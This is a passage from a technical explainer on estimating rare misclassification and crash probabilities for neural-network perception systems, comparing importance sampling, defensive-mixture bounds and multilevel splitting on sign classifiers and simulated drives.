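Deep IS needed half as many trials as Monte Carlo at the higher noise level and 43 times fewer at the lower one. At a noise level of 0.125, the 2022 paper reports 659 times fewer trials. The researchers calculated the number of Monte Carlo trials for that level from a formula because running them would have taken too long.

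The saving in trials grows as failures become rarer, as the theory predicts. But it is far smaller than in the one-dimensional example, where a few hundred trials were enough to estimate a rate of 2.9 in 10 million. This suggests that the mixture matched MicronNet's real failure regions only loosely.

### How far to trust the result

The reported failure rate is inconsistent with the reported number of Monte Carlo trials. Monte Carlo testing needs about 100 failures to reach a 10% relative error, so 18,181,798 trials imply a rate of 5.5 in a million. At the reported rate of about 2 in a million, it would need 50 million trials. The 2022 paper's simulated driving test has a similar discrepancy. Its reported crash rate is about 2 in 100,000, but needing 431,210 trials for a 20% relative error implies a rate of 5.8 in 100,000.

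The formula (1 − p)/(0.05p) also gives 18,181,798, to the nearest whole number, for p = 1.1 in a million. The number may therefore come from a calculation, although the conference version describes a Monte Carlo run of more than 18 million trials. If the stated rate is right, Deep IS was about 120 times as efficient as Monte Carlo. If the true rate is 5.5 in a million, the Deep IS estimate was more than 60% too low. The published figures don't show which rate is correct.

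Deep IS came within 2% of the Monte Carlo result, but this agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. At 2 failures in a million, 18 million trials produce only about 36 failures. The Monte Carlo result therefore has a relative error of about 17%, so the close match is partly luck.

Arief and colleagues stopped searching for dominating points after the first 100, which took 72 hours, and they say the full set is much larger. The solver looks for the nearest points first, so each missing point is less probable, but thousands of them together could contribute a lot to the misreading probability. If the 100 points were shared evenly among the 43 images, each image had only two or three, although it has up to 42 possible wrong labels.

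The surrogate may have been poor. The researchers trained it on 40,000 images without added noise to predict which ones MicronNet would misclassify, and it was right 96.5% of the time. If MicronNet classified 98.7% of those images correctly, always predicting success would have been more accurate. The 96.5% would be more impressive if the training set had a larger share of errors. Either way, the surrogate had learned which clean images are difficult, but the experiment required predicting which noise patterns make MicronNet fail on an easy image.

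More recently, Gao and Karniadakis improve the surrogate by repeatedly adding training points close to the estimated failure boundary, choosing points that differ from those they already have. They tested their method on problems with up to 100 dimensions, a tenth as many as the small sign images have. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use the same runs of the real system both to train the surrogate and to estimate the probability. This reduces the number of runs needed, which is useful when each one is resource-intensive.

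Comparing the methods by number of trials also leaves out the time the search takes. At 10,000 images a second, Monte Carlo testing runs 50 million trials in about an hour and a half. In 72 hours it could run 2.6 billion, enough to measure a rate of 4 in 100 million with a 10% relative error. For a small classifier at this noise level, Deep IS would therefore have taken much longer than Monte Carlo testing. The search saves time when failures are much rarer or when each trial is slow, as in a simulated drive.

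The 659-fold saving may also be overstated. It relies on a calculated number of Monte Carlo trials, which depends on the failure rate, and there was no Monte Carlo estimate of that rate at a noise level of 0.125. If the rate came from Deep IS and was too low because Deep IS missed a region, the calculation would exaggerate the saving by the same factor. The cited formula can also give 20 times as many trials as a 10% relative error requires, which would reduce the saving to about 33-fold.

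As a rough check, the margin formula for a single flat boundary at a distance of 0.93 gives rates of 9.7 in 10,000 at a noise level of 0.3 and 1.7 in a million at 0.2, close to the estimated rates. At 0.125 it gives about 5 in 100 trillion. At that rate, Monte Carlo testing would need about 2,000 trillion trials. A method 659 times as efficient would still need 3 trillion, which would take about ten years at 10,000 a second, so the researchers must have worked with a much higher rate. A curved boundary or one unusually fragile image could explain why their rate was higher than the formula's, but so could an error in the estimate.

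The estimate of 2 in a million measures only how noise affects 43 images, one per class, all of which MicronNet classified correctly without noise. Even if it were exact, it would cover very little of what a car encounters. MicronNet misclassifies 1.3% of the benchmark without added noise, about 6,500 times the estimated rate, so the estimate does not show how often MicronNet misreads signs overall.

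### Upper bounds that depend on the shape of the failures

Two variants of Deep IS aim to estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. They lower the surrogate's threshold for predicting failure until the predicted failure region should contain every real failure, and then estimate the probability of that region. If the region is too large, the estimate is too high, which is safer for a safety case than an estimate that is too low.

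At a noise level of 0.2, the original variant needed only 118,370 trials but gave a bound 14 times the Monte Carlo rate, or 2.9 in 100,000. The other variant collects its training examples in several rounds, each closer to the boundary. It needed 199,372 trials and gave a bound 9.5 times the Monte Carlo rate. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per noisy image, the classifier would fail under either bound, even though its actual rate of 2 in a million is a fifth of that limit.

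The guarantee depends on the failures being what Arief and colleagues call orthogonally monotone. This means that if a disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as large in every value must also cause one. This is plausible for some driving problems. If a car ahead brakes hard enough to cause a collision, braking harder at every moment will usually cause one too.

Pixel noise may not behave this way. Noise might brighten part of the digit 2 until it blends into the white background and the classifier reads a 7. Brightening the background as well would restore the contrast and perhaps the correct label, even though the second disturbance is at least as large as the first in every pixel. The bounds were above the estimated rate in the experiment, but they are not mathematically guaranteed to hold for sign images. According to the conference version, the ordinary Deep IS estimate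 has an even weaker guarantee.

### Letting an attack find the failures

An adversarial attack can search for a nearby failure by following the classifier's gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the scores, towards an image with a different label. This requires no surrogate or integer program. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to decide where to sample. Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a related software package, lets the user choose an attack or another search method to find the most probable failure point, then runs importance sampling from that point.

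The same package can also apply the margin formula to that point. Unlike the formula, importance sampling runs the real classifier on noisy images around the point, so it can correct for a moderately curved boundary.

Tit and Furon report accurate estimates for several networks on MNIST, whose images have 784 values, and CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and can't handle very high-dimensional images such as those in ImageNet, where classifiers commonly take about 150,000 values. A 48-by-48-pixel sign image has 6,912 values, which is between the sizes they tested and the size they rule out.

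A small error by the attack can be very costly. Suppose a flat boundary is 5 standard deviations away, but the attack finds a point on it slightly to one side of the nearest one:

| Distance of the point found | Trials for a 10% relative error |
| --- | --- |
| 5 (the nearest point) | 570 |
| 5.5 | 127,000 |
| 6 | 40 million |

If the tester runs only a few hundred trials from a point at 5.5 or 6, the estimate will usually be too low, because most of the failure probability lies near the true nearest point, where the trials seldom land. This is a milder form of missing a region altogether, and again the calculated relative error may not reveal it.

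Such an error is more likely in higher dimensions because small deviations add up. With 6,912 values, there are 6,911 directions along the boundary, and an error of 0.03 standard deviations in each moves the point from a distance of 5 to more than 5.5. For images of ImageNet's size, an error of less than 0.01 in each direction would have the same effect. The attack also has to find every important region, and an attack that always targets the nearest wrong label won't. A tester can at least run the attack once for each of the 42 wrong signs.

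### A bound that holds wherever the failures are

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper confidence bound that remains valid even if the tester has missed a failure region. They use a safeguard called a defensive mixture. A share α of the trials comes from a distribution aimed at the suspected failures, and the rest comes from the original noise distribution:

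q(x) = α × targeted(x) + (1 − α) × p(x)

Since q(x) is always at least (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If half the trials are drawn from the original noise, the largest possible weight is 2, compared with over 100 trillion for the trials that reached the missed region in the earlier example. On average, the trials also reach every region at least half as often as they would if all of them were drawn from the original noise.

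The exact binomial interval doesn't apply to weighted failures. Dietrich and colleagues instead adapt a general inequality for averages of bounded quantities, which gives, with confidence 1 − β:

failure probability ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, which are zero for trials that don't fail, and β is the allowed chance of error. This formula is the form in the paper's proof. The theorem statement puts the last term under the square root, which doesn't follow from the proof.

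The last term remains even when a test produces no failures and both Z and V are zero. For 95% confidence and α = 0.5, it is

7 × 2 × ln(40)/(3n) ≈ 17/n

To show that the failure probability is at most one in a million, the new bound needs at least 17 million trials, while the rule of three, which gives a bound of 3/n, needs 3 million. Lowering α to draw more trials from the original noise helps a little, but the new bound can't fall below 8.6/n even as α approaches zero. At α = 0.9, it can't fall below 86/n.

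A more realistic comparison allows for some failures. For a classifier whose misread rate is a third of the one-in-a-million limit, the new bound requires about 26 million trials, even if the targeted distribution is ideal and the estimate hardly varies. Monte Carlo testing that allows up to 10 failures requires only 17 million, and this classifier has a 97% chance of passing.

The new bound does better than counting when the true rate is close to the limit. If the classifier is only 20% better than required, a 97% chance of passing takes about 86 million trials using the new bound with an ideal targeted distribution, and about 280 million using counting. Two similar rates are hard to tell apart by counting because the number of failures varies so much by chance.

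The researchers tested their bound on systems with much higher failure rates. One test simulated a car braking behind another, with a failure probability of 0.8%, and their bound approached the true value faster than the binomial bound did. The other simulated a small drone with a failure probability of about 1.37%. After a million trials, with an allowed error of one in a million, their bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound was 1.43%. In both tests, the term that limits the bound for rare failures was negligible.

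A better inequality could reduce the 17 somewhat, but it couldn't remove the dependence on n. Any guarantee that holds wherever the failures are has to rule out failures in an unknown region that the targeted trials never reach. Only the ordinary trials can do that, and ruling out a region with a probability of one in a million takes 3 million of them. If half the trials are ordinary, the test needs at least 6 million in total. The few hundred trials in the one-dimensional example were enough only because we knew where all the failures were.

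A developer can therefore use importance sampling to estimate failure rates quickly and compare classifiers, then confirm a limit by counting failures directly when the trials run fast enough. At 10,000 images a second, confirming a limit of one in a million for one image takes about five minutes if no failures occur, and confirming one in a billion takes three and a half days. One in a trillion would take almost ten years, so a claim at that level has to rest on evidence that the search found every important failure region.

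For small networks, a proof can show where all the failures must lie. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) computes a region that contains every failure, using abstract interpretation, which follows ranges of values through a network instead of single inputs. Importance sampling then estimates what fraction of the region fails. Suppose the region contains 1 in 10,000 of all noise patterns, and 30,000 trials drawn inside it produce no failure. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 patterns inside the region fail, so the overall failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. Monte Carlo testing would need 300 million trials without a failure to establish the same bound. The reduction in trials depends on how tightly the region encloses the failures. If it contained half of all noise patterns, importance sampling would still need half as many trials as Monte Carlo testing.

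## Splitting a rare failure into less rare steps

Importance sampling works well only if the tester knows where the failures are. Splitting starts from ordinary noise and approaches failure in stages, none of which is rare. For example, one noise pattern in ten might bring a 20 sign noticeably closer to being misread, and one in ten of those might bring it closer still. If failure takes six such stages, its probability is one in a million.

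Splitting dates from a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on particle transmission. Structural engineers have used a version called subset simulation since 2001. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

### Scores and thresholds

Splitting needs a score that shows how close each noisy image came to failing. For a classifier, the usual score is

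s(x) = highest score of any wrong class − score of the right class

If the network gives "20" a score of 9 and its best wrong class, "70", a score of 4, then s = −5. The classifier fails when s reaches 0. The tester sets rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, so that every noise pattern above one threshold is also above all the lower ones. The failure probability is then a product:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1))

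For a flat boundary 4.75 standard deviations away, the failure probability is one in a million. Thresholds at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations split this probability into six factors of 0.1.

Nobody knows such thresholds in advance for a real network. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes fixed-level splitting, where the tester chooses the thresholds beforehand, from adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets each one from the scores of the current samples. Webb and colleagues use the adaptive kind:

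1. Draw N noise patterns from the noise model and compute their scores.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top tenth reach, or at 0 if that is lower.
3. Record the fraction of patterns at or above the threshold, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are N patterns again.
5. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
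6. Compute the new scores and return to step 2. Once the threshold is 0, multiply all the recorded fractions.

### Moving the copies

Without step 5, the N patterns would be duplicates of a few survivors and add no information. The moves form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. They have to spread the copies in proportion to how likely each pattern is under the noise model, or the next fraction will be wrong.

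For Gaussian noise, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a step that mixes the current pattern x with fresh noise n:

new pattern = (x + r × n)/√(1 + r²)

The division keeps the variance the same, so the new pattern is as typical of the noise model as the original. The tester chooses the step size r. With r = 0.1, it takes about 140 accepted steps for the correlation with the starting pattern to fall by half. With r = 0.5, it takes about 6, but more steps are rejected. A step from a pattern on a flat boundary 5 standard deviations out has a 40% chance of landing beyond the boundary with r = 0.1, and a 12% chance with r = 0.5.

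A simpler chain adds noise to x and accepts or rejects the result according to its likelihood. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) notes that this original Metropolis method fails in high dimensions because successive states are very highly correlated. For a sign image with 6,912 values, adding noise a tenth as strong as the original noise almost always makes the whole noise pattern less likely, so the chain would accept only about 1 step in 30,000.

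### What splitting costs

Suppose every threshold has a conditional probability of 0.1 and the N = 1,000 patterns at each level are independent. The relative error of one factor is √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%. The squares of these errors add up, so six levels give

√(6 × 0.009) = 23%

This takes 6,000 samples. Monte Carlo testing would need about 18.5 million trials for the same relative error at a failure probability of one in a million.

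In this ideal case the estimate is also right on average. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove this for adaptive thresholds, provided that each replacement is an exact, fresh draw from the noise above the current threshold. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) states that real applications rarely satisfy that condition.

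Chain steps only approximate such a draw, and each step needs its own run of the classifier. Including them, the cost with 1,000 patterns per level is:

| Failure probability | Relative error in the ideal case | Monte Carlo trials for the same error | Splitting, 100 steps per copy | Splitting, 1,000 steps per copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 23% | 18.5 million | 0.5 million | 5 million |
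| One in a billion | 28% | 12 billion | 0.8 million | 8 million |
| One in a trillion | 33% | 9 trillion | 1.1 million | 11 million |

Copies that remain correlated also increase the error. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) account for this in subset simulation by multiplying the variance of each factor by 1 + γ, where γ is a correlation term. If γ = 3, the relative error at a failure rate of one in a million doubles to 46%. Monte Carlo testing reaches the same error with 4.6 million trials, so splitting with 1,000 steps per copy would save no computation. At one in a billion, splitting would still take hundreds of times less computation than Monte Carlo testing.

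Correlation between levels also introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) describes this bias as negligible compared with the random error. That judgement assumes the chains have explored the region above each threshold.

### First tests on neural networks

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network small enough for formal verification. It has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 safety properties, formal verification had shown that 172 could be violated and 328 could not. Monte Carlo testing with 10 billion trials per property found no violations of 8 of the 172, the ones with the rarest violations. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for Monte Carlo testing.

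They then added uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount up to a fixed limit, to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Splitting with 10,000 patterns took a few minutes per estimate, while 5 billion Monte Carlo trials took about twenty minutes. On MNIST, 250 steps per copy gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values and needed longer chains. The largest network had about 2 million parameters and classified CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For that network, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and Monte Carlo testing took about an hour.

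The estimates from 30 repeated runs were so close together that the error bars are barely visible, and they matched Monte Carlo testing wherever it was feasible. For the collision network, the detailed comparison covers probabilities above about 3 in 10 million. Below that, the evidence for accuracy is that the runs agree and the estimates stabilize as the chains get longer.

The method can report far smaller probabilities. Webb and colleagues set a floor of exp(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and treat anything below it as zero, because the algorithm would otherwise run forever on a network that never fails. But nobody knows a camera's noise well enough for a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ to describe its behaviour on the road.

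They also tracked a network's failure probability during training designed to protect it against pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds of training.

### A pass-or-fail test

Tit, Furon and Rousset turned splitting into a test of whether a failure probability is below a limit. Their algorithm keeps N noise patterns, sometimes only two. In each round it discards the pattern with the lowest score, copies one of the others and alters the copy. The classifier passes if no discarded pattern has a score above zero after a set number of rounds.

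In the ideal case, the number of rounds can be calculated without knowing anything about the network. Let P be the probability that ordinary noise scores higher than the pattern discarded in a given round. Each round increases −ln(P) by an independent random amount with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1/N. The developer can therefore work out how many rounds leave a classifier exactly at the limit with, say, only a 1% chance of passing. For a limit of one in 10 billion, and with 40 chain steps per round:

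| Patterns kept | Rounds | Classifier runs | How far below the limit the failure probability must be for a 97% chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64 | 2,560 | about 20 million times |
| 10 | 267 | 10,680 | about 900 times |
| 20 | 512 | 20,480 | about 115 times |

The numbers of rounds come from the paper, and the last column follows from the same formula. A Monte Carlo test with no failures would need 46 billion trials for the same limit. The splitting test needs very little computation with only two patterns, but it rejects many classifiers that are far better than required.

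The guarantee applies to a finite number of patterns, which Webb and colleagues don't offer, but it holds exactly only as the number of chain steps approaches infinity. With two patterns, both descend from the same original after the first round, so the test reaches other kinds of failure only if the chain happens to move there.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with a formal verifier on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They set the limit at 10⁻⁵⁰. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe, but also 9 that the verifier found unsafe. Ten repetitions gave identical decisions. The researchers conclude that the limit was not low enough because the failing inputs are rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰. Chains that never reach the failing inputs would produce the same result, and the agreement between repetitions doesn't show which explanation is right.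 If the researchers are right, these failures would be too rare to matter under random noise.

On MNIST, with a limit of 10⁻³⁵, the test took about a second per image and passed 85% to 99% of images, depending on the noise level. On ImageNet, the researchers tested two large networks on 100 photographs each, with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 chain steps per round. The test needed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 classifier runs per photograph and passed 50% to 81% of them.

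### Following the gradient

The same researchers' 2023 paper gives reason to doubt results from such short chains. Tit and colleagues there compare black-box splitting with a version that uses the network's gradient to choose the direction of each step. Since a hard threshold has no useful gradient, they replace it with a weight

exp(−β × V(x))

V(x) is how far the score is below zero, and is 0 for a failure. At β = 0, all noise patterns have the same weight. As the algorithm raises β, patterns far from failure get less and less weight, until only failures remain. The failure probability is again a product of moderate factors, one for each increase in β.

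They estimated these failure probabilities for single images under uniform noise:

| Network and images | Largest change per value | Failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MobileNetV2 (3.4 million parameters), ImageNet | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| ResNet18 (11 million parameters), ImageNet | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

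The ImageNet experiments used about 10,000 to 400,000 classifier runs per estimate, counting each gradient as two. Monte Carlo testing would need about 3 trillion runs to estimate MobileNetV2's failure probability with a 10% relative error. In the MNIST example, 20% more noise multiplied the failure probability by about 600 million. For Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, the margin formula would give a factor of about 30,000 from the same starting probability.

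When the true failure probability was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the splitting method of Webb and colleagues gave estimates many orders of magnitude too low with short chains. It needed at least 500 steps per copy to come close to the right value, while the gradient versions needed 5 to 10. On MobileNetV2, the Webb method's estimates also tended to be too low, and they averaged zero in one setting with 20 steps. On ResNet18, it returned zero even with many patterns and long chains, although the failure probability is about one in 100 million.

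These errors are dangerous because a chain that explores too little makes the classifier look safer than it is. The 2021 test moves its patterns differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that its ImageNet results are wrong. But anyone who relies on a pass after 20 steps per round should check whether the classifier still passes with many more steps.

The gradient method has only asymptotic guarantees, and its developers tune one of its settings for each network. They also took their reference probabilities from long runs of the method itself. On MNIST, black-box splitting with long chains converged to the same value, which gives the reference some independent support. The ImageNet figures were not checked this way.

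### When the score misleads

Even perfect chain steps don't help if the score ranks noise patterns badly. According to *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations*, standard subset simulation assumes that the regions above successive thresholds gradually take on the shape of the true failure region.

Take again the classifier that fails when the noise z in one direction is above 5 or below −4. Suppose the score rises steadily as z approaches 5, but on the negative side stays low until z passes −4 and then jumps above zero. The 100 highest-scoring of the first 1,000 patterns will nearly always have z above 1.28, so the algorithm discards the negative values. It ends with an estimate of 2.9 in 10 million, the same as importance sampling centred on 5. The true rate is 3.2 in 100,000.

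In about 3% of runs, one of the first 1,000 patterns lands below −4. It survives every threshold, and its copies replace the other patterns within about three levels, so the estimate is around 1 in 1,000. These high estimates make the average over all runs correct, but the estimate from a typical run is far too low. Ten runs have a 27% chance of including a high estimate. In effect, the second region can be reached only through the ordinary noise drawn at the start, so splitting has no advantage over Monte Carlo testing there.

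A tester who sees one estimate of 1 in 1,000 among many near 3 in 10 million should not discard it as an outlier or average the logarithms of the estimates. If 3 runs in 100 give the high value, the average of the estimates is about 3 in 100,000, and averaging the logarithms underestimates this as about 4 in 10 million. Tit and colleagues describe underestimation as a well-known sign of an estimator that occasionally produces very large values.

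The tester learns the most from repeated runs by also varying their settings, such as chain length. If the estimates keep rising as the chains get longer, they have not converged. The tester can also compare the labels of the failing images across runs. If one run ends with 20 speed limit signs read as 70 and another ends with them read as 30, each run has probably missed part of the failure probability.

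*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handcrafted score with a learned one. A second network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the new score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. On 100 MNIST images, the average failure probability was 0.40%. A standard version of subset simulation estimated 0.96%, 2.4 times the true value, which the researchers attribute to badly set thresholds. SCARCE's estimates were within about 0.3% of the true average, but needed about 660,000 to 715,000 classifier runs, compared with 447,000 for the standard version.

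At a failure probability of 0.4%, Monte Carlo testing needs only about 25,000 trials for a 10% relative error, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare failures. Learning the score also requires examples of failures, which are hard to obtain for a classifier that almost never fails. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true value. This limits overestimates but not underestimates, which a safety case needs to guard against.

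### Splitting a simulated drive

In simulation, the tester can split the drive itself. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, simulated a four-second motorway lane change in which a LiDAR detector sometimes misses vehicles or misjudges their positions. Their score measures how close the car has come to breaking a traffic rule. The algorithm takes a drive whose score crossed a threshold, copies it up to that moment, and reruns the rest with fresh noise. The simulator supplies the new randomness, so Markov chain steps are unnecessary.

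They compared splitting with 250 Monte Carlo drives and with importance sampling that learned where to sample. A separate set of 100,000 Monte Carlo drives provided the reference values:

| Rule broken | Reference | Splitting | 250 Monte Carlo drives | Learned importance sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% | 0.0007% |
| Unnecessary braking | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0 | practically 0 |
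| Preserving traffic flow | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0 | practically 0 |
| Not overtaking on the wrong side | 0.005% | 0.035% | 0 | 0 |

Splitting gave usable estimates for three of the four rules, while importance sampling converged on a few unlikely failures or found none. For the rarest type of failure, the splitting estimate was about seven times the reference value, although that value is based on only about five failures.

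The comparison with Monte Carlo testing is less favourable to splitting once the reruns are counted. The algorithm reran 25 drives at each stage, and reaching a probability of 0.2% takes about 59 stages, so the total is about 1,700 full or partial drives instead of 250. With 1,700 drives, Monte Carlo testing would have a relative error of about 54% at that probability, while the splitting estimates had a spread of about 100%. Partial drives take less computation than full ones, but splitting may still offer no benefit for failures this common.

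Innes and Ramamoorthy also found that the result depended on how many drives they discarded per stage. Some choices often led to "extinctions", where all the remaining drives had the same score, so the algorithm couldn't rank them. A similar problem can occur with a sign classifier if the tester computes the score from probabilities rounded to 0 and 1. Using the network's raw class scores instead avoids this.

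For slow simulators, *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) combines conditional sampling with a series of increasingly accurate models. The method samples only where two successive models could give different results about whether the system fails.

### Splitting or importance sampling

The two methods have different requirements:

| | Importance sampling | Splitting |
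| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the classifier | Labels are enough for Deep Importance Sampling; attack-guided sampling commonly uses gradients | Class scores; gradients for the faster version |
| Preparation | A surrogate network or an attack to find the failures | A score that rises towards failure; no surrogate |
| Many dimensions | Small errors in locating the failures add up | Chains may need many more steps |
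| Error from a single run | Easy to calculate, but misses unknown regions | Harder to calculate, because the copies are correlated |
| Guarantee | A valid bound with a defensive mixture, which still needs many ordinary trials | A limit on the error rate of a test, if the chain steps are long enough |

For a curved failure boundary in 6,912 dimensions, taking more chain steps in splitting may be easier than accurately finding every important point for importance sampling. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of dimensions, but that objection is too sweeping for flat boundaries. Splitting needs a score, so if a supplier's sign reader outputs only a label, the tester has to use Monte Carlo testing or a form of importance sampling that needs only labels.

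None of these splitting experiments used traffic signs, but CIFAR-10 images are similar in size to traffic sign images. With 10,000 patterns and 1,000 steps per copy, estimating a failure probability of one in a billion takes about 80 million classifier runs. At 10,000 images a second, that is a little over two hours, compared with 116 days for Monte Carlo testing at about the same relative error in the ideal case. A developer can check the settings by raising the noise until Monte Carlo testing becomes practical, then comparing the two estimates. Agreement makes an error in the method less likely, though chains that are long enough at one in a million may still be too short at one in a billion.

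The failures found by splitting can also serve as centres for importance sampling, whose independent trials make the random error easier to calculate. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, combine the two methods throughout, raising the threshold in stages and adapting several sampling distributions at each one. They warn that an earlier combination with a single distribution could concentrate on one kind of failure and undersample the others. They tested their method on engineering benchmarks and count more than 20 dimensions as high, so it still needs testing on images with thousands of values.

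## From single images to the whole vehicle

Importance sampling and splitting can estimate how often noise makes a classifier misread one image. A car takes dozens of images of each sign and may compare its reading with a map or another sensor. The extra images and sensors reduce the risk only to the extent that they don't all fail together.

### Twenty images in a row

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, give the example of an obstacle detector that misses 1% of images. A crash happens if the detector misses the obstacle for a whole second, which is 20 images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is

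0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

and no fleet would ever have such a crash. Now suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because the sun is low, and that the detector then misses each image with probability 0.9. The hard encounters alone give

0.001 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.00012

or about 1.2 in 10,000. Yet the share of missed images has only risen from 1% to about 1.1%, so the two cases look almost identical in a test that counts images.

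Improving the detector in ordinary encounters does not change this figure. Halving the number of hard encounters halves it, and lowering the miss rate within them from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces it by a factor of about ten. The dependence between images determines the crash rate, and the average miss rate has little effect on it.

The same reasoning applies to signs. Let q be the chance that the classifier misreads one image in a particular encounter. Shot noise and most read noise are new in every image, so for a given sign in a given light the misreadings are roughly independent, and

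P(all n images wrong) = E[qⁿ]

where E is the average over encounters. Assuming independence throughout amounts to using (E[q])ⁿ instead, which is far smaller when q varies a lot. For 20 images of one sign:

| Chance of misreading each image (q) | All 20 wrong | More than half wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴⁰ | practically never |
| 10% | 10⁻²⁰ | 7 in 10 million |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 41% |
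| 90% | 12% | practically always |

A majority vote therefore removes nearly all misreadings from signs with a small q. It fails on signs with q near or above 50%. If the decision boundary is flat, the classifier misreads or very nearly misreads these signs even without noise. A few such signs therefore account for nearly all of the misreading rate per encounter, as they do for single images.

A developer who doesn't know how errors cluster can still put an upper limit on the rate of wrong votes. The vote on a sign is wrong only if more than half of that sign's images are misread. With equally many images per sign, the rate of wrong votes therefore can't exceed twice the rate of misread images. This limit holds however the errors depend on each other, but it doesn't account for any benefit from combining several images.

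### Simulating rare runs of misses

Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate the probability of a long run of misses by simulation. They tested an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. CARLA's images differ too much from real ones to show how a real camera system performs, so they replaced the detector with a perception error model, a small network that predicts the chance of a detection from data in the simulator. Its 14 inputs describe an obstacle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. They trained it on 37,498 obstacles in real photographs, each paired with the YOLO detector's response.

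In the simulation, a car follows another at 70 km/h with a gap of 15 metres. The car in front brakes abruptly, and the follower brakes once the detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. The detector checks for an obstacle every twentieth of a second. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash.

To reach the rare crashes, the researchers use importance sampling on the detector's responses. A second network learns, over ten rounds of 100 simulations, how much to lower the chance of detection at each distance. It leaves that chance almost unchanged while the cars are far apart and lowers it as the gap closes. A final 100 simulations give the estimate, with each crash weighted to correct for the extra misses:

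| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detector misses half the time | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| The same, with more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Making the detector miss half the time produces the most crashes but almost certainly the worst estimates, because it adds misses at distances where they do no harm. Crashes that include these extra misses are extremely unlikely under the original model, so they get tiny weights. The estimate rose by a factor of 18,000 when the researchers ran ten times as many simulations, so it had clearly not settled.

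The learned method is much better, but its standard error is still 76% of the estimate, even after averaging ten repetitions. Two other ways of scoring how close a simulation came to a crash gave estimates of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The three estimates agree to within a factor of about three, but nobody can check them by ordinary simulation.

A larger problem is that the method treats misses as independent once the 14 inputs are known. The model has no input for fog or a dirty lens, so if either hides the car ahead, the simulation in effect samples that condition again for every image. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the inputs probably don't explain all the variation, and mention weather, time of day and reflections. They also trained the model on one obstacle in one image at a time, so it couldn't learn whether misses persist from one image to the next.

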